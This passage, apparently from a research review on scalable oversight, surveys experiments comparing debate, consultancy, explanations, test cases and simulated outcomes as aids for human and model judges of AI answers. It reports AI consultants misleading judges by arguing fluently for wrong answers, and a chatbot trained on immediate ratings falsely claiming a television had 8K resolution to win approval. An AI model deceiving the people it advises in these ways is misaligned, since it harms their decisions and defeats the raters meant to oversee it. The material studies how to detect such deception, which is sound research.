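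Several findings suggest that quotations helped judges more than the arguments around them did. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. The researchers also tested quotations and arguments separately, though only with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. It was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, because the side with the wrong answer could mislead more easily in free text. In the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, adding arguments to quotations did not help crowd workers either.

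However, the amount of genuine text judges see does not explain debate's advantage. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, consultants quoted more per round than the two debaters together, and over a whole session they revealed 5.8% of the story, while debaters revealed 3.5%. Judges still did ten points worse with consultants. They lacked the passage that would have exposed a false claim, which a dishonest consultant has every reason to leave out. Even without a supporting quotation, a claim also deserves more trust when an opponent has had the chance to attack it than when it comes from a consultant.

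In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, one adviser with checked quotations added 18 points over no help, and an opponent added ten more. This split is rough because the first step compares different sets of questions. The experiments lacked a condition in which people who cannot read the story see both sides' quotations without any argument. Parrish and colleagues made such a comparison, but their judges had the story. The null results of 2022 are therefore compatible with the gains of 2023 and 2024, since opposing debaters may help mainly by finding the right evidence in a text that the judge can't search.

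An information gap of this kind is also easy to close, in principle, by giving the judge the story and enough time. Access to the material doesn't by itself close a gap in expertise, since someone who doesn't know SQL can look at a whole query and still have no idea whether it is right. In early trials with models as judges, Khan and colleagues found no benefit from debate when the debaters were more capable than the judge but had no extra information.

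### Non-programmers asked what a function returns

A group at New York University tried to create a gap in expertise using human judges. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, an account of two pilots from 2024, describes how five people with no programming experience judged disputes about code. All five had already judged for Khan and colleagues. They saw a short Python function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output the function gives. They could use a search engine.

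Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies, two of each per judge. The first pilot used GPT-4 Turbo and fairly easy functions. The second used Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and harder functions, like those companies set in job interviews.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| First pilot (GPT-4 Turbo) | 8 of 10 right | 10 of 10 right |
| Second pilot (Claude 3 Opus) | 8 of 10 right | 9 of 10 right |

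Consultancy's lead means little with so few sessions. Fisher's exact test on the two pilots together gives *p* ≈ 0.34, even if sessions with the same judge are treated as independent. The researchers had wanted to simulate an AI that understands things no human does and can exploit that advantage. A dishonest consultant should often succeed in such a situation, but here it almost never did, so they thought the set-up was not a valid test and the result was not evidence against debate.

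The models argued poorly for wrong answers. One easy function counts the sentences in a text that begin with the word "I", and the input was "Hello world". A consultant assigned the wrong answer, 1, talked about the function's "abstract evaluative condition", and the judge noticed that it never gave a concrete reason. Another consultant asserted that 14 is less than 5. Claude 3 Opus refused to argue for a wrong answer if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and it sometimes switched sides. Harder questions led to fewer refusals, but also to more mistakes by the model defending the right answer. In the second pilot, judges gave the right answer an average probability of 88% when the consultant argued against it, and only 66% when the consultant argued for it.

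Some questions were also easy enough for a beginner to answer. One judge reported working through the computation step by step without relying on the models. Other judges relied on consistency, which is a weak guide because a capable but dishonest consultant can also be consistent. One of them believed a consultant because it gave the same evidence however the judge phrased the question, and that consultant was right.

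The search engine was meant to help judges check claims, as checked quotations had for stories. In theory, a dishonest debater could invent rules for Python, and a judge who doesn't know the language would need an outside source to dispute them. The judges made only one or two searches per session. Some searched for variable names, which programmers can choose freely, so there was nothing to look up. A rater needs some expertise even to know what to check. A reader of the account suggested that judges could have asked both models what to search for.

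Running the function once would have settled all of these questions. The researchers deliberately withheld that option because they were interested in questions that nobody can check so easily, but it is the obvious help to offer someone rating real code. Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates concerned the same function, with 8 and 3 as input and 22 and 222 as the possible answers. The function looks like a routine for writing 8 in base 3, which would give 22. But the published code subtracts 3 at each step instead of dividing by 3, so it returns 222. A judge who recognises the function's apparent purpose may well be misled by it.

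Running the code would not show whether the user wanted 8 in base 3, in which case the function is faulty. Debaters could usefully argue about that, because it concerns what the user asked for. In the pilots, they argued instead about how Python works, which requires no judgement.

### Unfamiliar science and false beliefs

In experiments that Carro and colleagues published in October 2026, the judges also lacked knowledge of the subject, but the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, was much stronger. One of the ten topics was mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules. Most of the 507 participants chose between two statements, read a debate of three short turns per side, and chose again. Each participant judged one dispute.

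The researchers also recorded people's general beliefs about the topic, and arranged for about half of each group to hold a false belief. They wrote the false statements to fit that belief. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably reject the statement that the United States restricted an existing market for them in the 1970s, and prefer one that mentions only exploratory research. People with a false belief therefore tend to score below chance, which can pull a whole group's accuracy below 50%.

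| What people did between their two answers | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate (later discussed it with other people) | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate (later discussed it with two AI models) | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the change in the first row is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.028). That group started unusually low, at 41.3%. The other three groups had the same mixture of true and false beliefs and started at 50% to 52%, so the low start is probably partly bad luck. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, for which 41.3% is about 1.7 standard errors below 50%. A group that starts low by chance is likely to improve somewhat anyway. Combining the three groups that read a debate, using the sizes their percentages imply, gives a rise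 from about 48% to 59%. Ten points is probably a better estimate of the improvement from debate here than the 16 points in the first row.

Consultancy did not help, but the evidence that its results differ from those of debate is weak. The final accuracies of 57.6% and 48.8% are only about 1.2 standard errors apart.

Combining judges' votes improved accuracy more than letting judges talk to one another. The researchers sorted individual answers into groups afterwards and weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence. These groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Discussion did not improve judges' accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Confidence was also somewhat useful for selecting verdicts, as 74% of judges who were at least 75% sure after a debate were right.

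Another group answered a question about a different aspect of the topic after the debate. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic flight might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. If the debate had corrected the underlying belief, it should have helped with this question too. The group was right 58.4% of the time, but the confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so the effect may not carry over at all.

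Even after a debate, about four in ten individual verdicts were wrong, far more than in the debates about stories. The judges of the story debates had checked quotations, while the judges here had to weigh one model's account of an unfamiliar subject against another's. The experiments differ in too many other ways to say how much of the gap this explains. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, without having experts verify them, and the questions called for facts more than long reasoning. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a lay rater could follow a debate over a proof or a large program.

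### Contested claims

Strong opinions might be harder to correct than vague ones. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. Of the 68 judges, half shared the mainstream view of the pandemic and half were sceptical of it. GPT-4o played debater and consultant, with access to relevant sources that it had to cite. No condition gave the judges the sources alone, so it is unclear whether they would have done as well by reading the evidence themselves.

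| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Mainstream judges started out barely more accurate than sceptics. A sound general view does not settle specific claims, and may even make them harder to judge. For example, one true claim was that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, which a person who believes in masks might hesitate to accept. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was large for mainstream judges but not statistically significant for sceptics (*p* = 0.2).

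In consultancy, a lone adviser can easily mislead the judge. The published counts imply that judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in 84% of the sessions in which it was right and 63% of those in which it was wrong. Even judges who began with the right answer gave it up about half the time when a consultant argued against it fluently and with citations.

Having an opponent made mainstream judges less likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one. They did so in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Rahman and colleagues found no significant difference in this rate among the sceptics.

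## Experiments that compare concrete evidence with explanation directly

Test cases helped the programmers who used TiCoder, and checked quotations seem to have helped the judges of debates about stories. These results can't show which kind of help works better, because the tasks, people and models all differed. A direct comparison requires trying both on the same items, and only a few experiments come close to doing that.

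### Assertions with and without comments

An assertion is a line of code that states a condition and raises an error if the condition is false. Programmers use assertions to check the output of functions, which are small self-contained pieces of a program. Language models can write assertions from a plain description of what a function should do, so the programmer has one line to review instead of the whole function. But the programmer must still notice when the assertion itself is wrong.

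In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well programmers judge assertions written by LLMs. The 86 participants could all read Python, and two thirds were professional developers. Each participant got ten short functions, each with a description and an assertion by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and had to say whether the assertion was correct. They could assume the functions worked. About half of the assertions were wrong, meaning they would raise an error on at least one correct output.

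One function takes two lists and returns the values they share, sorted and without repeats. This is the wrong assertion for it:

```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
    if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

Here `l1` and `l2` are the two lists and `ret` is the function's output. The assertion goes through the first list and keeps every value that also appears in the second list and occurs exactly once in the output. It then sorts these values and compares them with the output. The condition about occurring once only checks for repeats in the output, but the repeats that cause trouble are in the first list.

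Suppose the lists are [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], so the correct output is [1]. The value 1 appears twice in the first list, and the assertion keeps both copies because 1 occurs once in the output. It then compares [1] with [1, 1] and raises an error, although the function's output is correct.

Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion recognised it as wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function recognised it as correct. This was the widest gap among the 26 functions, but the percentages are consistent with groups of only 10 and 13 people. Running the faulty assertion on the two sample inputs in the function's description would not have exposed the error, because it passes when the first list has no repeated value, as in both samples. A test case that exposes the error needs such a repeat, just as a test of the pets query needs two students with the same first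 name.

Across all functions, participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and rejected 49% of the wrong ones. More experienced programmers did no better. Average confidence was about 4 out of 5, whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not the participant judged it correctly. Participants who caught a wrong assertion had spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted one.

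The gap was reversed for a function about matching parentheses, where 82% of participants caught the wrong assertion but only 18% recognised the correct one. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from particular assertions, and a general tendency to trust AI can't explain all the errors.

Kaufman and colleagues also varied the explanation. Some assertions had no comment. Others had a plain-English comment that described the condition exactly, made it sound stricter or looser than it was, or made it sound stricter in some ways and looser in others. If the assertion was wrong, an exact comment described the wrong condition accurately. For the example above, it would read something like "The output equals the sorted list of those values in the first list that also appear in the second and occur once in the output." To notice the error, the reader would still have to think of a list with a repeated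 value.

The researchers had predicted that comments would help, but having a comment made no significant difference to accuracy, for right or wrong assertions. People were right least often when the comment left out part of the condition (54.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% with no comment). The researchers call this difference anecdotal. The significant difference was between incomplete and exact comments (*p* = 0.037), but it might not remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Incomplete comments had a clearer effect on confidence, raising it from 3.99 to 4.25 (*p* = 0.005).

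Ten more programmers thought aloud while judging assertions, which gives some idea of why people miss errors. They often compared the assertion with the description clause by clause, which works well when a clause is missing but less well when every clause is present but one does the wrong thing. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion wrong, they worked through an example on which it would fail. But in 14 of those 18, they already suspected a fault and used the example to confirm it. People who suspect nothing may never look for a counterexample, so they would gain most from being shown one.

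The experiment didn't measure how much it would help to see the result of running an assertion, because no condition showed that result. Assertions are also harder to judge than the test cases in the TiCoder experiment, because an assertion must hold for every input and checking it is much like reading a small program.

### Describing a program or asking about its output

An older paper, *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015), compared descriptions of programs with questions about what the programs produce. The experiment used software that extracts data from text files. The user highlights a few examples of the text to extract, and the software searches for programs that would highlight the same text. There can be an enormous number of these programs, and they may highlight different text in the rest of the file. The software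 runs the program it ranks highest and displays the result.

The researchers added two aids. One described the program in English and let the user replace any part of it with an alternative from a list. The other ran alternative programs on the user's file and looked for a place where their results differed from the current program's. It then asked the user what to highlight there, treated the reply as a new example and searched for programs again. APEL also asks about cases where candidate programs disagree, but it makes up its own data instead of using the user's file.

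Suppose a user wants the authors' names from a paper's bibliography. One correct description of a program that finds the list of authors is "extract everything between first whitespace and first occurrence of Dot after CamelCase", but the researchers admit that even a programmer would have trouble coming up with it. To answer one of the questions, the user only has to decide whether an author's name is "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards", which the user can see on the page.

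Twenty-nine people extracted data from three files. They had the basic software for one file, the descriptions for another and the questions for the third, and the researchers varied which aid went with which file. The researchers counted errors by checking between 6 and 13 places in each file where they knew programs were likely to go wrong.

People made fewer errors with the questions than with the basic software (*p* = 0.01). The evidence that the descriptions reduced errors was weaker (*p* = 0.06), and the two aids did not differ significantly. Neither made people slower. Of the 29 people, 27 used the questions when they had them, but only 13 used the descriptions. The researchers suggest that the descriptions may have reduced errors only because people spent longer looking at the screen. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the questions 5.4 for usefulness and the descriptions 4.2.

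Besides being about concrete outputs, the questions directed the user to a doubtful part of the program, and the user's reply corrected it automatically. With a description, the user had to find the mistake and choose a replacement. To separate the effect of this extra help from that of concrete outputs, Mayer and colleagues would have needed descriptions that also pointed to the doubtful part. Only one participant had never programmed, so the experiment provides little evidence about lay users. More than 50 other people gave up before the end, so those who finished may have been unusually patient.

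### Passages and explanations for factual claims

A rater can check a factual claim by comparing it with a passage from a trusted source. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared how well passages and explanations helped 80 crowd workers judge claims. The claims came from a dataset of statements that people had written using Wikipedia and meant to fool others. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true.

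The researchers divided the workers into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten paragraphs that search software had retrieved from Wikipedia. A third saw a short explanation by ChatGPT of why the claim was true or false. A fourth saw two ChatGPT explanations, one for the claim and one against it. The last group saw both the paragraphs and the single explanation. ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, wrote all the explanations from the same retrieved paragraphs, and its single explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

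| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |

People judged claims correctly 74% of the time with ChatGPT's explanation, 73% with the paragraphs and 59% with neither. They took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were less accurate than people who had no help. ChatGPT itself was right 78% of the time, so people who read its explanation did no better than if they had accepted every verdict.

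If the rates in the table stayed the same regardless of how often the AI was right, people would be more accurate overall with paragraphs if the AI were right less than about 70% of the time, and with explanations if it were right more often. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, people would reach 84% accuracy with explanations and 78% with paragraphs. They would still accept 65% of the wrong explanations, and they would reach 95% accuracy by accepting everything.

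Explanations for both sides resemble a debate without replies. When ChatGPT's single explanation was wrong, seeing both sides raised accuracy from 35% to 56% (*p* = 0.009). When it was right, accuracy fell from 87% to 73% (*p* = 0.008). Most often, people chose the side that seemed more convincing, and ChatGPT could argue convincingly for false claims. One false claim was that Joe Torre, a baseball manager, ranked third in career wins. ChatGPT supported the claim by repeating that he was third and opposed it by stating that he was fifth. Without a passage to check, a reader who doesn't follow baseball can't tell which is true.

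In other cases, ChatGPT failed to argue its assigned side, so both explanations supported the same verdict. People often took this agreement as a clue and accepted that verdict. This clue would be rarer with a model that can argue well for either side.

Adding the explanation to the paragraphs did not help people catch ChatGPT's mistakes. On claims ChatGPT got wrong, people who had both were 43% accurate, compared with 54% for people who had only the paragraphs. Based on the published standard deviations, the difference is about 1.4 standard errors, so it may be due to chance. People who overruled a wrong explanation usually relied on the paragraphs if they had them. Those who had only the explanation most often overruled it because it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected the claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York,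 even though its explanation said he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

### Links, explanations and contradictions

A larger experiment with a later model confirmed that explanations make people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. An AI system that the researchers called Theta answered each question. Some answers came with an explanation by GPT-4o, some with three links to web pages, some with both and some with neither. Each person saw each of these four combinations twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

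| What came with the AI's answer | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| An explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The figures for wrong answers are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible. The differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages.

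Without links, explanations raised people's accuracy by 11 points when the AI was right and lowered it by almost five when it was wrong. People rated how well the AI had justified its answer almost the same whether the answer was right (5.52 out of 7) or wrong (5.51). Links alone improved accuracy in both cases. Adding an explanation to the links raised accuracy by a further 6.5 points when the AI was right but lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong.

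Links would probably have helped more if people had opened them more often. People opened them in only about a quarter of cases, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the answer they were checking was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Since people chose whether to look, some of this difference may be because more careful people opened more links. Most people who opened a link still got these questions wrong. A link leads to a whole page, such as a country profile, and the reader still has to find the relevant line. The quotations in the debates about stories saved judges that search.

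Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make the share about half. People who saw a contradictory explanation were right 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% for those who saw a consistent explanation for a wrong answer (*p* = 0.002). Kim and colleagues had not planted the contradictions, and only three questions had them, so something else about those questions may explain the difference. The result fits Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps when it contains something the reader can verify. In the Brazil example, a reader could check the answer by dividing one population figure by the other.

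### Showing the outcome before the rating

The value of advice often depends on what happens after someone follows it. Liang and colleagues distinguish between two ways of estimating that value. The foresight value is the benefit a person expects immediately after hearing the advice. The hindsight value is the benefit that a separate simulator predicts from what the person then does. In simplified notation:

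foresight value = Σ *b*(*s* given the advice) × *U*(*s*, *a*)

hindsight value = Σ *P*(*s*) × *U*(*s*, *a*)

The sums run over the possible facts *s*, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. Here *a* is the person's action, *U* is the benefit of that action if *s* is true, *b* is the person's belief after the conversation, and *P* is the probability the simulator assigns to *s*.

An adviser can raise the foresight value by making a product sound better, because this changes *b*. It doesn't change *P*, as long as the simulator doesn't use the conversation to predict how the purchase turns out. The advice then affects the hindsight value only through the person's decision *a*. An adviser that exaggerates gains nothing from the false belief itself, because the simulated customer still gets the same television.

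In one of the shopping examples, a simulated customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot's product information lists 8K resolution for option A, at $1,860, and option C, at $1,438. It lists option B at $1,010 but doesn't specify its resolution. A Llama 2 chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K resolution, and the customer chose B. A version trained with simulated outcomes recommended C.

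Liang and colleagues score a purchase at −1 if the product lacks the required feature. If it has the feature, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. Buying nothing scores zero. A customer who believes the false claim about B and a customer who buys C on honest advice therefore both expect a score of 1, so ratings given at this point can't separate the two chatbots. If the first customer then learns that B lacks 8K resolution, the score for B drops to −1, while C still scores 1.

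In the user study, 200 people each went through one of ten shopping scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned half to a Llama 3 chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half to one trained with simulated outcomes. A larger Llama model supplied the training ratings for both. Participants learned which feature they needed, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product had the feature. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

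| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before people knew the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one gave much worse advice. After they learned the outcome, the ratings differed by more than a point. This is good evidence that outcomes help people rate advice, but participants saw the true outcome and not a model's prediction of it, so the study did not test whether people would notice a wrong prediction. It also had no group that received an explanation or critique of the advice instead of the outcome.

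### When the simulation is wrong

The closest evidence on faulty simulations comes from training without human raters. Liang and colleagues replaced their 70-billion-parameter simulator with the 7-billion-parameter model that they were training as the adviser. The smaller simulator was less accurate, but the average score of customers' decisions fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, which was still much better than the −0.71 from immediate ratings without simulation.

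Some simulator errors can still do harm, despite the argument about distortion. Suppose the simulator wrongly treats all cheap televisions as having 8K resolution. The chatbot gains nothing by lying about any particular television, but it earns higher ratings by steering customers to cheap ones. A consistent error like this can therefore reward bad recommendations, and a rater who reads that the customer was delighted would have no obvious reason to object.

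A simulation can also be accurate but leave too much out. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them for $950 and option B for $770, but a chatbot trained with simulated outcomes said only A had them. The customer bought A and got adjustable racks, as the chatbot had said. The simulation showed only the outcome of the chosen product, so it did not show that the customer could have saved $180. Liang and colleagues also trained chatbots with simulations that included the alternatives, which would expose this kind of omission.

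Harm that occurs after the simulation ends will not affect the rating either. Liang and colleagues derive a limit on how much this can matter when someone compares two advisers. Suppose each step into the future counts *γ* times as much as the step before, where *γ* is less than 1, and the benefit at each step lies between *r*min and *r*max. If the simulation covers the steps up to *N*, the difference it finds between the advisers is off by at most

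*γ*ᴺ⁺¹ × (*r*max − *r*min) / (1 − *γ*).

With *γ* = 0.9 and benefits between 0 and 1, the most an adviser could achieve over all time is 10. Stopping the simulation at step 10 can make the comparison wrong by up to 3.1, and stopping at step 50 by up to 0.05. These limits cover only the error from stopping early and assume that the simulation is accurate up to that point.

### No direct trial of test cases, critiques and debate

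No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned lay raters to test cases, critiques and debate on the same items. In such a trial, one group judging the pets query would see the table with the two Alices and the query's output. A second group would read a critique that describes the problem, a third would read a debate in which one side raises it, and a fourth would get no help. The trial would also need correct queries, paired with passing tests, mistaken critiques, and debates in which the critic is wrong.

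The experiment by Si and colleagues comes closest in structure to a comparison of all four kinds of help. Lay people judged claims from the same collection using evidence from Wikipedia, an explanation, or arguments for both sides. But the opposing arguments included no rebuttals, and nobody saw a critique of a proposed answer. Readers also have to work out more for themselves from a Wikipedia paragraph than from a well-chosen test case.

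In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 125 participants to four layouts of the same kind of help. Participants checked step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems. They detected 73.5% of the errors in plain text and between 80.6% and 85.6% in interactive displays, one of which showed the steps as lines of simple code and another as a diagram. If layout alone can make a difference of 7 to 12 points, researchers who show test cases in a neat table and critiques in a dense paragraph could mistake the effect of layout for that of the evidence. The study used 450 faulty solutions and only 50 correct ones, so it is better suited to measuring missed errors than false alarms.

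Other designs combine kinds of help without comparing them. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, programmers could also run their code on ten hidden test cases, but the AI's solutions had no faults for the tests to reveal. In the code debates in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge may call a program wrong only on the basis of a specific input and a traced wrong output. This puts a test case inside a debate, but the judges are AI models. Some of the business users studied by Virk and Liu wanted concrete results, but none received them.

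A trial would also have to compare using assisted raters with simply accepting the AI's answer. *Confirmation bias* recommends this comparison after re-examining earlier, more optimistic results on simple forms of oversight. Those results were probably due partly to human evaluators knowing things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Lay raters judging SQL would have little such advantage beyond knowing what the request means.

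The number of judgements needed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If one kind of help leads people to catch 50% of wrong answers and another 65%, each group would have to judge about 170 wrong answers to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need somewhat more in practice, because judgements by the same person are not independent. Kaufman and colleagues collected more than 700 judgements. It would be harder to give each group the same information in a different form. A critique that includes the table with the two Alices contains everything the bare test case does, plus a sentence saying why "Alice" is the wrong output. Nobody has measured whether lay raters need that sentence, or whether they would believe an equally fluent sentence that wrongly faults a correct query.

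## Experiments in which an AI model takes the rater's place

Experiments with people are slow. The debate trial by Michael and colleagues took more than four months to produce 250 verdicts. To save time and money, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used language models as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, which let them compare several kinds of help on 128 questions from each of nine datasets. In the experiments for *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a model-judged debate about a programming problem cost only about six cents, not counting writing the program.

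Researchers can also choose how much weaker a model judge is than the debaters, and show the same debates to several judges of different ability.

But a weaker model may know more about medicine or Python than any lay rater and still fail at a step that most people find easy. It also has its own biases. Kenton and colleagues found that model judges often favoured an answer because of its position. Judges from Google's Gemini family also rated GPT-3.5 as a less persuasive debater than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because models prefer text written by models in their own family. Experiments with model judges can show whether a form of help contains something a less capable judge can use, but not whether a person would use it.

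### Debates with and without an information gap

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when the judge can see everything the debaters see. In three of their datasets, only the debaters could read the article that a question was about. Five others, including exam questions, school mathematics and logic problems, had no article, so the judge's only possible disadvantage was being less capable than the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

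With the information gap, debate beat both consultancy and the judge's unaided guess for every judge except Gemma, the weakest. But all four judges did best when they had the article.

Without the gap, debate still beat consultancy, but it was hardly better than letting the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 gained from debate (*p* = 0.037), while the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro was not significant (*p* = 0.1). Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better without debate. The result for Gemini 1.5 Pro matters less because it was judging debates between copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models because developers train them mostly to answer questions directly.

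Being assigned a wrong answer handicaps a consultant, so Kenton and colleagues looked separately at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it had chosen itself. It chose correctly on 88% of the questions with an article and 84% of the text questions without one. The judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent that had to object to every chosen answer, even a right one, the judges were much better at noticing when the answer was wrong but slightly worse at recognising when it was right.

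### A critic that is free to agree

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed the requirement that the critic object to the proposer's answer. The proposer, a stronger model, wrote an answer and argued for it. The critic, a second copy of the same model, decided whether it agreed and argued for its view. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defended its answer and there was no critic.

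The experiments used 976 programming contest problems, with hidden tests as the ground truth, and 120 grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 collection. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a rule. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong. The judge saw the full problem and answer but could not run any code.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which is the average of two scores, one for wrong answers and one for right answers. The score for wrong answers is

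F1 = 2 × *wrong rejected* / (2 × *wrong rejected* + *wrong accepted* + *right rejected*).

The score for right answers uses the same formula, with *right accepted* in place of *wrong rejected* and the same two kinds of error. Suppose again that 80 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts everything scores 89% on right answers and zero on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 44%. A judge that rejects 10 of the 20 wrong answers and 10 of the 80 right ones scores 87.5% on right answers and 50% on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 69%. Both judges are 80% accurate, but macro-F1 penalises the one that never rejects an answer.

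| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Debate's lead over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
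| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |

The first three leads are statistically significant and the last two are not. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge wrongly accepted an answer in 16.0% of all verdicts after consultancy and 8.7% after debate. About a quarter of the programs were wrong, so the share of wrong programs it accepted fell from roughly 60% to roughly a third. The judge wrongly rejected an answer in about 3.5% of all verdicts under both methods.

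The judge's instructions accounted for some of debate's 14-point lead over consultancy. They told the judge to distrust the proposer and construct its own counterexample, which made it reject too many correct programs in consultancy, where it saw only one side's argument. With simpler instructions, consultancy improved and debate's lead fell to 7.3 points. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that was also debating, the lead fell to 3.3 points with the original instructions and 1.9 points with the simpler ones, the latter no longer significant. Debate's score stayed between 83% and 85% throughout. The critic therefore helped most when the judge was weak or badly instructed.

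The extra text and computation do not explain the gain on programs. Elasky and colleagues also tested two independent consultants, each defending its own answer. Two consultants did no better than one with the larger Qwen pair, and did worse than one with the smaller pair.

### Why rebuttals added nothing

The judges did just as well when they saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's first message. In the three pairs where debate helped, the verdicts with and without rebuttals agreed 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round of debate and three.

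In the grid puzzles, critics objected to a right answer in less than 2% of the debates, so the proposer had few false critiques to correct. With the smaller Qwen pair, critics did so in 10.7%. The proposer's replies with this pair reduced wrongful rejections from 11.4% of verdicts to 7.5%, but increased wrongful acceptances from 11.1% to 14.9%. The replies seem to have made this judge more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong.

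These results concern single verdicts by models, so they do not show that people can judge well without rebuttals. In Michael and colleagues' trial, some human judges made mistakes because they ended a debate before the other side could reply.

### One objection that the judge checked and one that it didn't

In one programming problem, the program receives two numbers, *n* and *s*, and must build a tree with *n* points. A tree is like an organisation chart, with one point at the top and every other point directly below exactly one other. A point's subtree consists of that point and all the points anywhere below it. The sizes of all the subtrees, counted in points, must add up to *s*.

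The sum of the subtree sizes is smallest when every other point is attached directly to the top one. The top point's subtree then has size *n* and the other *n* − 1 subtrees each have size 1, so the sum is 2*n* − 1. The proposer's program treated a request as impossible only if the requested sum *s* was less than *n*. For *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, it therefore tried to build a tree, although the smallest possible sum is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

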